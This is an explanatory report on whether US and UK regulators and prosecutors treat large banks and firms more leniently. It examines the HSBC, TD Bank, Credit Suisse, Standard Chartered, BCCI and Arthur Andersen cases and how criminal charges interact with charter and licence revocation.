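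Banks with stricter examiners also lent less, including to businesses, where defaults were lower than on property loans. Some, but probably not all, of the lost lending would have gone to borrowers who would never have repaid it. By the end of 2018, there was no clear difference in lending between the two groups. In a crisis, a lenient regulator may therefore protect borrowers as well as bankers, at least for a few years.

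This evidence comes mostly from community banks and doesn't cover the largest banks. Correia and colleagues had to leave out all national banks and every bank with more than $10 billion in assets, because examiners don't alternate in the same way at those banks. Larger banks have joint or continuous examinations.

These studies still help in judging evidence about large banks. Nobody thought the failure of one community bank would bring down the financial system, yet regulators kept some open when stricter colleagues would not have, so leniency must have causes other than size. If a large failing bank stays open for an extra year, regulators might have given a small bank part of that time too. Only the rest could be special treatment for size, and none of these studies measures it directly.

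### More supervision and fewer sanctions?

Regulators are harder on large banks in that they watch them more closely. Grammatikos and Papanikolaou cite Eisenbach and others (2016), who found that US supervisors devote more resources to larger, more complex and riskier banks. According to Correia and colleagues, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020) found that banks that receive more supervisory attention hold safer loans and have steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

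Closer supervision of large banks complicates any comparison of failure rates. If it keeps large banks out of trouble, fewer of them will fail even if regulators are just as willing to close them as small banks. A low failure rate among large banks could therefore reflect strict earlier supervision, but it could equally mean that regulators supervise large banks heavily because they know they could never close them. Failure rates and measures of supervisory attention would be the same in either case, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

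Regulators can take enforcement actions against banks of any size, but Brookings counted the formal actions of the three main federal bank regulators from 2015 to 2025 by regulator, not by bank size. The number of banks fell by about 30 percent over that time, from 6,182 to 4,336, so the counts need adjusting for the number of banks each agency supervised. After that adjustment, the FDIC's actions were roughly flat between the years before the pandemic and the years after it. The OCC's rose, mostly because of a spike in 2024 that Brookings could not explain, and the Fed's fell even further behind those of the other two.

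We still can't tell much from these totals about how large banks are treated, because a rise in actions against small banks could hide a fall in actions against large ones. A breakdown by size would help, but it would not account for the fact that a bank with thousands of branches has far more opportunities to break a rule than a bank with three. Suppose that in one year a regulator takes four actions against a large bank that committed 40 violations, and one action against a small bank that committed two. The large bank faced more actions, but it was treated much more gently relative to its violations, because the regulator acted on 10 percent of them, compared with 50 percent of the small bank's. The public can't make this comparison because it sees only the actions.

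### Why misconduct is harder to measure

Testing for conduct forbearance would require a different kind of study. A researcher would have to find banks of different sizes that had committed similar offences, check that the regulator had grounds to withdraw each licence, and compare the outcomes.

Even with good records, there might be too few cases to tell whether large banks are treated more gently. Suppose that a regulator withdraws the licences of 5 percent of small banks that commit a serious offence, and that a researcher finds 20 large banks that committed the same offence and all kept their licences. If the regulator treated every bank alike, there would still be a 36 percent chance of this happening. The researcher would need to find 59 large offenders, all of which kept their licences, for that chance to fall below the 5 percent that statisticians usually require. Few regulators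 are likely to have dealt with 59 large banks that committed comparable offences, so most of what we can learn about conduct forbearance has to come from individual cases.

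## What happened when HSBC and TD Bank risked their US charters?

HSBC in 2012 and TD Bank in 2024 admitted serious failures to stop money laundering through their US banks, and both kept their charters. The Comptroller of the Currency never held a hearing on either charter, because federal prosecutors settled each case in a way that didn't require one. There is good but indirect evidence that the prosecutors in HSBC's case feared a guilty plea might harm the financial system. The evidence about TD is much weaker.

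### When a conviction puts a charter at risk

Congress tied bank charters to money laundering convictions in 1992. Under *Violation of provisions of chapter* (12 U.S.C. § 93(d)), the Attorney General must notify the Comptroller when a court convicts a national bank of money laundering. The Comptroller must then issue a notice of intention to terminate the bank's charter and schedule a hearing. If the conviction is instead under the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to maintain controls against money laundering and report large cash transactions, the Comptroller may take these steps but doesn't have to.

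The Comptroller's rule for these proceedings, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), covers only the same offences. How a criminal case ends therefore determines what the Comptroller can do about the charter under this law.

| How the criminal case ends | What follows for the charter |
|---|---|
| Conviction for money laundering | The Comptroller must issue a termination notice and schedule a hearing |
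| Conviction under the Bank Secrecy Act | The Comptroller may issue a notice and schedule a hearing |
| Conviction under the general conspiracy statute | Nothing, because the law does not list this offence |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | Nothing, because there is no conviction |

Even a conviction for money laundering doesn't oblige the Comptroller to revoke the charter. In making that decision, he or she must take five things into account:

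- how far directors or senior executives knew of the crime or took part in it
- how far the bank had policies designed to prevent it
- how fully the bank cooperated with investigators
- how far the bank has added controls since
- how far closure would threaten the local community's access to deposits and credit.

Only the last of these concerns closure's harm to others, and it refers to a local community. The list doesn't mention the wider financial system or other countries. A Comptroller could perhaps consider them anyway, since the law doesn't describe the list as complete, but Congress gave little guidance on the danger that worried officials most in HSBC's case.

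A termination notice might also cause much of the damage that closure would, because companies with deposits above the insurance limit, and other banks that trade with the accused one, can leave within days. They may not wait to see how the Comptroller weighs the five factors.

After a money-laundering conviction, the law requires the Comptroller to open a case, much as the 90-day deadline limits the choice about closing a bank that has run out of capital. But prosecutors still decide whether to seek a conviction and under which statute, so they can avoid triggering a hearing if they think it would be too dangerous.

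### HSBC, 2012

The fullest account of the HSBC case is *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee that quotes internal Treasury emails at length. It needs some caution because the committee did not officially adopt it and the staff were political opponents of the administration they were criticising. The Justice Department never handed over its own records of the decision, although it let the committee see a selection that, according to the staff, revealed little. The emails are therefore good evidence of what officials told one another on conference calls, but weaker evidence of why the Department's leaders decided as they did.

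HSBC is based in London, and its subsidiary HSBC Bank USA holds a national charter. According to the Justice Department's announcement of its settlement with HSBC, the subsidiary had far too few anti-money-laundering staff from 2006 to 2010. It put Mexico in its lowest risk category and failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate. Drug traffickers laundered at least $881 million through the US bank. HSBC also let about $660 million in payments that broke US sanctions pass through American banks, partly by removing references to countries such as Iran from payment messages.

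By late August 2012, the Justice Department had proposed a settlement sum to HSBC. On 4 September several US agencies held their weekly call about the bank, joined by the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised British banks. Jennifer Shasky, head of the Justice Department's money-laundering section, told them for the first time that the Department was considering asking HSBC to plead guilty to Bank Secrecy Act offences. Dennis Wood, a Treasury sanctions official, called this a "bombshell" in an email three days later. He also wrote that Shasky's section had recommended the guilty plea internally and that he expected to learn soon whether senior officials had approved it.

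A guilty plea to these offences would have allowed, but not required, the Comptroller to open charter proceedings. The threat to HSBC's charter therefore depended on one official's decision, and the other agencies could have asked him what he would do.

The British government objected quickly. On 10 September George Osborne, the finance minister, wrote to Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, and copied the Treasury Secretary. Osborne suggested that the United States was demanding more from British banks than from American ones in comparable cases, and warned that prosecuting a bank as important as HSBC could spread financial trouble, with "very serious implications for financial and economic stability, particularly in Europe and Asia".

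On the next day's call, Shasky said the Department was still "very strongly considering" a prosecution, but its leaders first wanted to understand the collateral consequences better. The OCC's staff said that after a guilty plea, the Comptroller would have to decide whether to hold a hearing on revoking the charter. They could not rule out a hearing and thought he would probably consult the Deputy Attorney General.

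FSA officials described HSBC as the second most systemically important bank in the world and warned that even the threat of losing its charter could cause a global financial disaster. They wanted every agency to have contingency plans ready and asked for urgent talks with senior Justice Department officials, though they did not argue outright against a prosecution.

It is hard to know how seriously to take the FSA's warning. The agency knew HSBC well, and a bank that moves dollars around the world could plausibly do a lot of harm if its partners suddenly stopped dealing with it. But the FSA was also HSBC's home regulator. According to a Treasury briefing, Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo had complained that the FSA was "particularly problematic on enforcement" and was taking a light touch at the industry's request.

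There is little sign that US officials made their own estimate. David Cohen, a senior Treasury official, later testified that the Justice Department had asked the Treasury how a criminal case against HSBC might affect the financial system. The Treasury had replied that it could not offer a meaningful assessment, and it later told the committee that it had found no analysis of this kind. The Justice Department had also asked for the views of the Fed and the OCC, which may have been more helpful. The most alarming claim about C, the harm that closure does to others, seems to have been an unquantified statement by foreign officials on a conference call.

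For several weeks after that call, the prosecutors did not join the weekly discussions. On 7 November HSBC's executives came to Washington to argue against a guilty plea. Attorney General Eric Holder attended the meeting, and the Department offered a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would file charges but drop them later if the bank met agreed terms. A Treasury lawyer who passed on the news the next morning reminded his superiors that a guilty plea would probably have had serious consequences for the bank, including a hearing on its charter.

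Although the offer was supposed to be "take-it-or-leave-it" and final within a week, the two sides negotiated until 11 December, and HSBC won some changes. Under the Department's draft, an executive with a failing compliance score would have lost the whole year's bonus. The final agreement covered only senior executives, who "could" lose the bonus if they failed.

HSBC admitted the facts, agreed to pay about $1.92 billion and promised to improve its controls. The agreement ran for five years, and the Department kept the right to prosecute if the bank broke it. No HSBC employee faced charges.

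In the small model earlier, a fine can replace the threat of withdrawal only if it is large enough to deter the firm. One analyst put HSBC's settlement at about five weeks of its income, according to a *Rolling Stone* article that the Republican staff quote. Officials do not seem to have worked out what sum would deter a bank that no longer feared for its charter. The Treasury's sanctions office adjusted its figure to match the $375 million that prosecutors had proposed, although one of its lawyers had complained that the office could not properly review many of the transactions.

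### What officials told Congress

On 6 March 2013 Holder told a Senate committee that the size of some financial institutions made it "difficult for us to prosecute them" when a charge might damage the national or even the world economy. He added that this had an "inhibiting influence" on the Department's ability to reach outcomes "that I think would be more appropriate". The second remark is more revealing because it implies that he did not think milder sanctions worked as well. However, he was speaking about large institutions in general and did not name HSBC in the passage.

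He took much of this back on 15 May, when he told a House committee that people had misconstrued him. "Banks are not too big to jail," he said, and the Department would bring any case it could prove beyond a reasonable doubt. The committee's Republican staff accuse him of misleading Congress, since the evidence against HSBC was strong enough for his own specialists to recommend a guilty plea and for the bank to admit the facts.

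The accusation is fair about the strength of the evidence, but Holder also said in his May answer that prosecutors have to consider innocent people whom a case might hurt. A week later Mythili Raman, who then ran the Department's criminal division, testified that collateral consequences are "never the dispositive factor" in a decision not to prosecute a company. The Department's position may therefore have been that HSBC's importance was a factor but not the deciding one. The Treasury emails don't rule this out, but they contain no other reason of similar weight.

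The day after Holder's first testimony, a different Senate committee questioned the regulators. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how many billions a bank had to launder before anyone would consider closing it. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, Comptroller Thomas Curry and Jerome Powell, then a Fed governor, replied that revoking a charter would depend on a criminal conviction. Powell said the Justice Department had "total authority" over that. *Senate Hearing 113-10* records Curry's promise that he "would not hesitate" to start the process if a court convicted a bank of money laundering.

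Curry was unlikely to have to act on this promise, because no conviction was in prospect. The system is also circular. Prosecutors had worried about seeking a guilty plea partly because the Comptroller might put the charter in question, and the Comptroller could not use the 1992 law until prosecutors had won a conviction. A tougher Comptroller might even make convictions of very large banks less likely, because prosecutors who believe he will open charter proceedings against any convicted bank have a stronger reason not to seek one.

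Senators from both parties were unimpressed. Mark Warner, the chair, complained that everyone seemed to be passing the "hot potato", and pointed out that the regulators could remove individual bankers without waiting for the Justice Department. When Senator Jeff Merkley asked how the officials would explain to an ordinary citizen that the outcome was fair, Powell admitted that he couldn't.

### How prosecutors weigh harm to bystanders

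Holder had helped to write the rule that his prosecutors were applying. In 1999, as Deputy Attorney General, he issued the Justice Department's first guidelines on charging corporations. According to a note by the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges (Weil 2014), prosecutors could consider the collateral consequences of a conviction, but were to think "first and foremost" of the public benefits of indicting a corporation that deserved it.

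The Department made far more agreements that let companies avoid conviction after it indicted the audit firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 and the firm collapsed. It made two or three a year in the three years to 2002, and averaged nearly 30 a year from 2006 to 2013. The criticism that followed Andersen's collapse probably explains a good part of the increase, though officials also came to think the agreements worked well.

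The U.S. Department of Justice said in a December 2024 letter that its policy requires prosecutors to consider eleven factors before charging a company. Most concern the offence and the company's response to it. The eighth is collateral consequences, which include disproportionate harm to shareholders, pension holders, employees and others not shown to be personally to blame, as well as the effect on the public.

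The rule applies to companies of every size, but it is likely to help large ones more. A bank with 30,000 employees can point to more innocent people than a bank with 30 can, even if both committed the same crime. Prosecutors who apply the rule honestly may therefore treat large firms more gently without ever deciding to make an exception for them. (They might also conclude that a larger firm's crime was more serious, which would pull the other way.)

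### The guilty pleas of 2014

In May 2014 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping Americans evade taxes. Weil called it the first conviction of a large financial institution for a financial crime in the United States in more than a decade. The bank paid about $2.5 billion and kept its licences, which shows that a large bank can survive a guilty plea, although the authorities had prepared carefully for this one.

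Prosecutors met the Federal Reserve and Benjamin Lawsky, New York's chief bank regulator, to discuss how to punish Credit Suisse without putting it out of business, according to unnamed people cited in Business Standard's *Credit Suisse pleads guilty, fined $2.6 bn*. They also agreed to announce the plea after US markets closed. Fortune's *Credit Suisse got off easy* (2014) also reports that prosecutors sought promises from state governments and made sure with the Fed and the Securities and Exchange Commission that the bank would keep its charter and broker-dealer licence. Weil, relying on press reports, mentions assurances from the Fed and Lawsky's department.

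Official statements support part of this story. On the day of the plea, Lawsky's department said it had decided not to revoke the bank's state licence (The Irish Times, *Credit Suisse pleads guilty to tax evasion*). The Swiss government welcomed the fact that the settlement involved "no licence withdrawals" (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council takes note of agreement between US Department of Justice*, 2014). The SEC granted waivers that protected other parts of the bank's business, and two days later the Federal Reserve Bank of New York announced that Credit Suisse could keep trading government securities with it.

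It is therefore fairly clear that New York had decided by the time the public learned of the plea. It is less certain whether regulators gave prosecutors firm promises beforehand, because that account depends on press reports. New York's agreement doesn't seem to have been automatic. Two days after the plea, Carrier Management (2014) reported that the talks had at one point reached an impasse with Lawsky, who was investigating whether the bank had lied to state authorities and who had a record of extracting large penalties by threatening licences, as he had with Standard Chartered.

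The French bank BNP Paribas also pleaded guilty in 2014, to breaking US sanctions, and kept its New York licence. But the evidence of advance assurances concerns Credit Suisse and doesn't establish that BNP had them too.

If the reports about Credit Suisse are right, prosecutors could convict a large bank once its regulators had indicated that they would not close it. The OCC's staff had given no such assurance about HSBC in 2012. Conviction and licence withdrawal may therefore each make the other harder to use, at least against the largest banks, because a serious threat to a bank's licence discourages prosecutors from seeking a conviction. Weil concluded that companies could now argue that it would be unfair to charge them unless the government had obtained similar assurances on their behalf.

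Other factors may explain some of the difference between the two cases. Credit Suisse's crime was a tax offence, which does not put a national bank's charter at risk under the 1992 law. The Department had also just faced a year of criticism over Holder's testimony and may have badly wanted a conviction.

### TD Bank, 2024

TD Bank, N.A., a subsidiary of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank, is the tenth-largest bank in the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, it did not monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts, one of them with the help of five employees.

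On 10 October 2024, TD Bank and its immediate parent holding company pleaded guilty to different offences. The terms come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2024) with the bank and a later letter from the Department.

| | The bank | The holding company |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | One count of conspiracy | Failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme and failing to file accurate reports of cash transactions |
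| National bank charter | Yes | No |
| Does the 1992 law apply? | No, because the conviction is under the general conspiracy statute | No, because the company has no charter to lose |
| Criminal fine and forfeiture | About $453 million | About $1.43 billion |

TD Bank conspired to run an inadequate anti-money-laundering programme, file inaccurate reports and launder money. A bank convicted of actually committing any of these offences can face a hearing on its charter. But TD was convicted of conspiring to commit them, under a statute that the 1992 law does not mention. In its charges against the holding company, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) again described the bank's own conduct as a conspiracy.

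Three weeks later, Warren (2024) accused the Department of "absurd legal gymnastics". In a letter to its leaders, she argued that they had avoided the most obvious charge against the bank, money laundering, because it would have forced the OCC to issue a termination notice and hold a public hearing. They had then let the holding company plead guilty to the remaining offences, even though the violations had all occurred inside the bank.

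Her argument about money laundering has some merit. One TD employee who saw a customer buy $1 million in bank cheques with cash asked how that was not money laundering, and a colleague answered that it "100% is". But the central offence was inadequate monitoring. The plea agreement links the laundering conspiracy to the five employees, who took payments to help move about $39 million to Colombia, while customers laundered most of the $671 million through accounts the bank wasn't watching properly. A prosecutor could reasonably regard the bank's own role as closer to gross neglect than to money laundering.

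Warren's point about the holding company is harder to answer. If the bank itself had pleaded guilty to the programme and reporting offences, the Comptroller would have been allowed, but not required, to hold a hearing. The Department could have punished the bank for its main wrongdoing and left the charter to the OCC's judgment. Instead, the Department's choice of defendant and statute left the Comptroller with no decision to make.

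The U.S. Department of Justice replied on 12 December. It explained who had pleaded guilty to what, set out the eleven factors, and confirmed that it had consulted the OCC, the Fed, the FDIC and Canada's bank supervisor. It wrote that it had "carefully" taken these consultations into account when choosing the charges, and that they were especially important when the target was a global systemically important bank. It also pointed to the size of the penalty and the independent monitor that TD had to accept.

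The Department neither confirmed nor denied that it had shaped the charges to avoid a hearing. The omission was probably not an oversight, since Warren had raised the point directly and the Department acknowledged in its reply that she had mentioned the termination law. But it is not an admission, because prosecutors rarely explain why they chose one charge over another. There could also be an ordinary reason for this choice, such as the convenience of covering three kinds of wrongdoing in a single count.

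In the plea agreement, prosecutors were a little more explicit about bystanders, writing that they had considered the potential consequences for TD's employees, investors and customers, most of whom had played no part in the crime. They did not say how much this mattered compared with other considerations, such as the bank's cooperation.

TD would not necessarily have lost its charter at a hearing. According to the plea agreement, its controls were plainly inadequate and senior managers understood that they had not kept up with the risks, which would have counted against the bank. Its record on cooperation was mixed, because it had handed over a great deal of evidence but had not told prosecutors about a well-known gap in its monitoring. TD had begun to fix its controls, which would have helped its case, as would any evidence that its branches were hard to replace. A Comptroller could have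 weighed all this in public and let TD keep its charter with conditions. The OCC did act against TD on the day of the plea, imposing a cease-and-desist order, a $450 million penalty and a limit on the bank's growth.

### Do these cases count as forbearance?

A case counts as forbearance only if the regulator had the power to withdraw the licence. On a strict reading, neither case shows forbearance by the OCC under the 1992 law, because it could not start proceedings against HSBC without a conviction, or against TD without a conviction for one of the listed offences.

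But this seems too generous to the government as a whole. It had the power to put both charters at risk, but Congress had divided that power between two agencies, and the prosecutors' decisions determined whether the Comptroller could use its part. The FDIC might also have acted without a conviction, because it can end a bank's deposit insurance over unsafe practices. Neither the Treasury emails nor the Justice Department's letter suggests that anyone considered this.

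The facts probably gave grounds for a hearing in both cases. HSBC admitted the conduct that the money-laundering section wanted it to plead guilty to, and TD pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit the offences that the law lists. Only a hearing could have settled whether there were grounds for revoking either charter.

The sequence of events in HSBC's case suggests that concern about collateral consequences may have influenced the decision. Specialists recommended a guilty plea, foreign officials warned of a disaster, and the Department's leaders asked about collateral consequences. Two months later, they offered a milder deferred prosecution agreement. Another possible explanation is that they thought such an agreement was just as good as a guilty plea. Lanny Breuer, who ran the criminal division, said so in a speech in September 2012, according to Weil. Holder's remark about "more appropriate"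 outcomes makes this less convincing as a full explanation.

Haste is another possible explanation, though a weaker one. Federal agencies were hurrying to finish before New York's regulator, which had already settled with Standard Chartered without them. Early in September officials expected an agreement without a conviction to take about two weeks and a guilty plea to take until the end of the month. By November both dates had long passed, so saving a week or two can't have mattered much. HSBC's importance remains the best explanation of why the specialists did not get their guilty plea, but only the Justice Department's own records could confirm it.

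The evidence that TD's importance decided its treatment is weaker. Nobody has published emails like the Treasury's, and the only evidence is an unusual choice of charges, a general reference to collateral consequences and a list of regulators whom prosecutors consulted. The OCC was on that list, but the Department's letter does not make clear what its officials said. If they told prosecutors that they would rather not have to hold a hearing, the regulator chose forbearance in private, before it had any formal decision to make, and a strict reading of the first condition would miss this. If they only explained what the law required, the prosecutors made the choice.

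## Has a large firm's licence ever been withdrawn or credibly threatened?

Regulators have occasionally closed large offenders and credibly threatened others. In 2012 New York's financial regulator threatened to revoke Standard Chartered's licence and settled with the bank eight days later. In 1991 several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) on the same day. The audit firm Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after a criminal conviction, and defence lawyers have since cited its collapse as a reason not to prosecute large companies. That argument looks weak for companies in general but stronger for firms that need a licence.

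### Standard Chartered, 2012

In 2012, Standard Chartered was a London bank with over 1,700 offices in 70 markets. It had held a New York licence since 1976, and its branch there mainly cleared dollar payments for foreign customers, about $190 billion a day. On 6 August 2012, in the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Order Pursuant to Banking Law § 39* (2012), Benjamin Lawsky accused the bank of hiding about 60,000 payments for Iranian clients, worth at least $250 billion, over almost ten years. Its staff had deleted Iranian names from payment messages or typed over them, so that the New York branch would not stop the payments to check them against US sanctions.

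Lawsky said he had grounds to revoke the licence, and ordered the bank to:

- appear on 15 August and show why he should not do so
- show on the same day why he should not suspend its dollar clearing until a formal revocation hearing
- accept and pay for a monitor of the Department's choosing, starting immediately.

Any fine would have to wait for a later hearing. The threat to suspend dollar clearing was probably the most alarming part of the order, because clearing was the branch's main business and a suspension could have begun within days. A foreign bank without a New York licence would also lose direct access to the US market, which NDTV's *Standard Chartered may lose New York licence over Iran ties* describes as a devastating blow.

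Investors took the threat seriously. According to Reuters' *Standard Chartered rejects New York bank regulator's claims on Iran dealings* (2012), the threat wiped $17 billion off the bank's value. Some of that fall must have reflected other fears, such as large fines from federal agencies, so it doesn't measure how likely investors thought revocation was.

Gulf Business' *Standard Chartered Questions New York Action* reports that the bank said Lawsky had misread the law and that less than $14 million of payments had broken US rules. Until November 2008, those rules allowed some Iranian payments to pass through New York if they began and ended at non-Iranian banks abroad. But six of the seven violations that Lawsky alleged concerned false records, obstruction or failure to report misconduct, which a bank can commit even when the underlying payments are legal. In 2006, for example, New York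 regulators asked for a year's figures on Iranian payments. The bank found 2,626 payments totalling over $16 billion, but gave the regulators figures for only four days.

The hearing never took place. On 14 August, Lawsky announced that the bank would pay his department $340 million, accept a monitor for at least two years and have the Department's examiners on site (*Statement from Benjamin M. Lawsky, Superintendent of Financial Services, Regarding Standard Chartered*, 2012). The two sides agreed that the conduct "involved transactions of at least $250 billion", which does not mean that all those transactions were illegal. Standard Chartered, in *DFS agreement is announced* (2012), described the settlement as still under discussion. A later order by the New York State Department of Financial Services dates the formal agreement to 21 September.

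The bank's value fell by 50 times the penalty, which came to about 25 days of the group's 2011 profits. Lawsky had put the bank's fees from the Iranian business at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the bank may have paid New York little more than it had earned, although other US agencies had yet to settle with it. If the episode deterred other banks, the week of uncertainty about the licence probably deterred them more than the fine did.

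### Why New York could make the threat

Lawsky needed neither a conviction nor other agencies' agreement. His department had licensed the branch and could revoke that licence after its own hearing, whereas under the 1992 law the Comptroller had to wait for prosecutors in HSBC's case. On the day of the order, Standard Chartered (2012) said it was already discussing its past conduct with Lawsky's department, the Justice Department, the Treasury's sanctions office, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and New York's district attorney. A decision that needed all of them to agree would presumably have taken much longer and might have been milder.

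The harm from closure would also have fallen largely outside New York. Lawsky could close a branch with $40.8 billion in assets, but not the bank itself, which would have kept its offices in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Customers there might have suffered badly if their dollar payments had stopped, but a state official has less reason to worry about them than the Treasury or the Federal Reserve, which deal with foreign governments and are expected to prevent financial crises. In the small model's terms, Lawsky may have been working with a lower C. He did not estimate in his order how revocation would affect the bank's customers.

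Standard Chartered's New York branch was not its only route into the dollar system, because other banks could also clear dollars. According to the order, the bank's general counsel suggested in 1995 that it send payments for sanctioned countries through a rival's New York operation, so that the rival would be the one breaking US rules. Moving $190 billion a day would, however, have been much harder than moving a few payments.

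The Department also still had to establish its reputation, since New York had created it only in 2011. Morrison and White's theory suggests that punishing a bank can expose its regulator's own mistakes. New York had made one in 2007, when it lifted an earlier enforcement agreement with the bank because it believed the bank had fixed its controls. By accusing the bank of lying to examiners, Lawsky could blame the bank for that mistake.

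We don't know whether he would have carried out the threat, because he could have issued the same order just to get a quick settlement. The case does show that a threat can work on a large bank even when the regulator has good reasons not to carry it out, as long as the bank can't be sure that the regulator won't. It also helps to explain why federal agencies hurried to settle with HSBC before New York could.

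### BCCI, 1991

BCCI is a clearer example because regulators did close it. It had offices in about 70 countries and reported assets of around $20 billion. Its senior managers worked mostly in London, but its two main banking companies were registered in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, so no single regulator was responsible for the whole group. Shortly after the accountants Price Waterhouse reported fraud on a huge scale to the Bank of England, authorities in Britain, Luxembourg, the United States, the Cayman Islands and elsewhere acted together to shut the bank down on 5 July 1991.

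Acting together mattered because a bank can move money between countries faster than regulators can hold hearings. If Britain had acted a week before the others, depositors elsewhere would have rushed to withdraw their money, and managers would have had time to hide assets.

Lord Justice Bingham, a senior judge, examined the Bank of England's supervision of BCCI at the British government's request. His report, published in October 1992, criticised the Bank for not pursuing the truth about BCCI rigorously enough. The Bank had relied too much on Luxembourg's supervisor, although it knew that BCCI's managers ran the business largely from London, and it had responded weakly to warnings. In January 1990 BCCI pleaded guilty in Florida to laundering drug money. That spring BCCI's auditors told the Bank of England that some of BCCI's transactions were false or deceitful. The Bank let BCCI stay open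 and supported a rescue paid for by Abu Dhabi, whose ruling family and government became the majority owners.

For most of the 1980s, the Bank of England's inaction looks more like a failure to find out about wrongdoing than forbearance. Its conduct in the fifteen months from the spring of 1990 is harder to excuse. By then the Bank knew of serious wrongdoing at BCCI and had the power to revoke its British authorisation, but preferred a milder remedy. This may have been because closure would have cost depositors a great deal, while a rich shareholder was offering to cover the losses. That would be a respectable reason, but regulators protect large firms in general for very similar reasons.

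BCCI's closure is weaker evidence of how regulators would treat a sound bank that broke the law. BCCI's fraud had hidden losses large enough to make it insolvent, so regulators had little left to preserve once they discovered them. It was also less important to the financial system than its size suggests, because few other large banks depended on it. Regulators might have waited much longer to close a profitable bank that cleared payments for hundreds of others.

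### Arthur Andersen, 2002

Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and audited Enron, an energy company whose accounts began to unravel in October 2001. According to *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003), Andersen's auditors learned on 19 October that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had opened an inquiry into Enron. Four days later they began destroying Enron documents, and they continued until the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena in November. In March 2002 prosecutors charged the firm with one count of obstructing justice, and in June a jury convicted it.

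Under SEC rules, a felony conviction disqualified Andersen from auditing public companies unless the SEC granted a waiver. The firm closed its public audit practice at the end of August. By then its US workforce had fallen from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000.

On 31 May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction. The offence applied only to people who were conscious of wrongdoing (Congressional Research Service, *Jury Instructions*, 2005), and the trial judge had not told the jury that it had to find this. The decision did not establish that Andersen was innocent, and it came too late to save the firm, which had lost its clients and had no chance of returning (Greenhouse, *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal*).

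No licensing authority had decided that Andersen should close. As in HSBC's case, its right to do business depended on what prosecutors did, but they prosecuted Andersen without knowing how the licensing authorities would respond. The SEC had refused to promise Andersen a waiver if it pleaded guilty, and state regulators, who could revoke its state licences, had made no promises either. Twelve years later, prosecutors reportedly settled such questions in advance for Credit Suisse.

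Andersen also turned down terms that might have saved it. It wanted a deferred prosecution agreement, but the Justice Department insisted that the firm as a whole admit wrongdoing, and Andersen would admit only that some of its employees had done wrong.

Milder sanctions had already failed with Andersen. In 1996 federal prosecutors gave it a deferred prosecution agreement over its work for a property company, partly to spare innocent employees. In June 2001 the SEC fined it $7 million for false audit reports on Waste Management and obtained an injunction against further violations. By then Andersen had promoted one of the partners the SEC suspended in that case, and his new duties included protecting the firm from lawsuits. He also devised the document policy at the centre of the Enron case. Prosecutors therefore had some reason to doubt that a third lenient settlement would change anything.

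### Did the indictment destroy Andersen?

Brickey argues that Andersen's own failings caused its collapse. Some clients began leaving in January 2002, after the firm disclosed the shredding but before there was serious talk of charging it. Delta Air Lines, FedEx and Merck had all left by the time prosecutors made the indictment public. Even without an indictment, Andersen expected to lose up to a quarter of its US revenue. It also faced many lawsuits over failed audits, and in late June another of its clients, WorldCom, disclosed a $3.8 billion accounting fraud.

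This is a good reason to doubt that Andersen was healthy before prosecutors charged it, but a firm that loses a quarter of its revenue can still survive. *Indicting Corporations Revisited* accepts that many problems contributed to the firm's failure, but finds a clear causal link between the conviction and Andersen's inability to audit public companies, which for an audit firm "amounted to death". The indictment most likely turned a severe crisis into certain collapse. It is unknown whether a smaller Andersen could have survived WorldCom as well.

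According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, defence lawyers argued that the government had prosecuted Andersen, the firm had closed as a result, and thousands of innocent people had lost their jobs, so prosecutors should rarely if ever charge a company. They repeated this argument for years, and the growth in deferred prosecution agreements after 2002 suggests that it helped to persuade the Justice Department. The argument omits the clients who had already left and the earlier settlements that had not worked. It is persuasive partly because the Supreme Court's reversal made the job losses look pointless as well as cruel.

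### What happened to other convicted companies

One collapse can't show how dangerous convictions usually are. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, looked at what became of the publicly traded companies that US courts convicted between 2001 and 2010, using a public database compiled by the law professor Brandon Garrett. He found none that had failed because of its conviction. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the figures from a draft of the study:

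| What became of the company | Number |
|---|---|
| Still in business and listed on the same exchange, with no merger or change of name | 36 |
| Merged or bought on favourable terms | 11 |
| Failed, but not because of the conviction | 4 |
| Failed because of the conviction | 0 |
| Total | 51 |

Markoff concludes that the Justice Department should convict more companies and keep deferred prosecution agreements for exceptional cases. His findings are strong evidence that a conviction doesn't usually destroy a company. They are weaker evidence against a risk as small as 5 percent, though a 5 percent risk of another collapse like Andersen's might well worry a prosecutor. If each conviction carried that risk, there would still be about a 7 percent chance of seeing no such failure among 51 convictions.

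The bigger problem is how companies entered the sample. If prosecutors offered deferred prosecution agreements to the companies they thought most fragile, the ones they convicted would have been unusually likely to survive. Andersen is missing from the sample because it was a partnership with no publicly traded shares.

Markoff's case for convictions also depends on convictions deterring crime better than deferred prosecution agreements do. Alexander and Arlen point out that critics of these agreements have tended to assume without examination that an agreement damages a company's reputation less than a conviction does. If the damage is similar, prosecutors gain less by insisting on a guilty plea.

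A conviction can do more damage to a firm that needs a licence than to most other companies. A manufacturer that pleads guilty to a pollution offence may pay a fine and lose some customers, but it can still make and sell its products. An audit firm that loses permission to audit loses its core business, and a bank's customers may leave before any decision is made about its charter. To account for this, Markoff would have prosecutors ask whether a conviction threatens a company's core business and use deferred prosecution agreements where it does.

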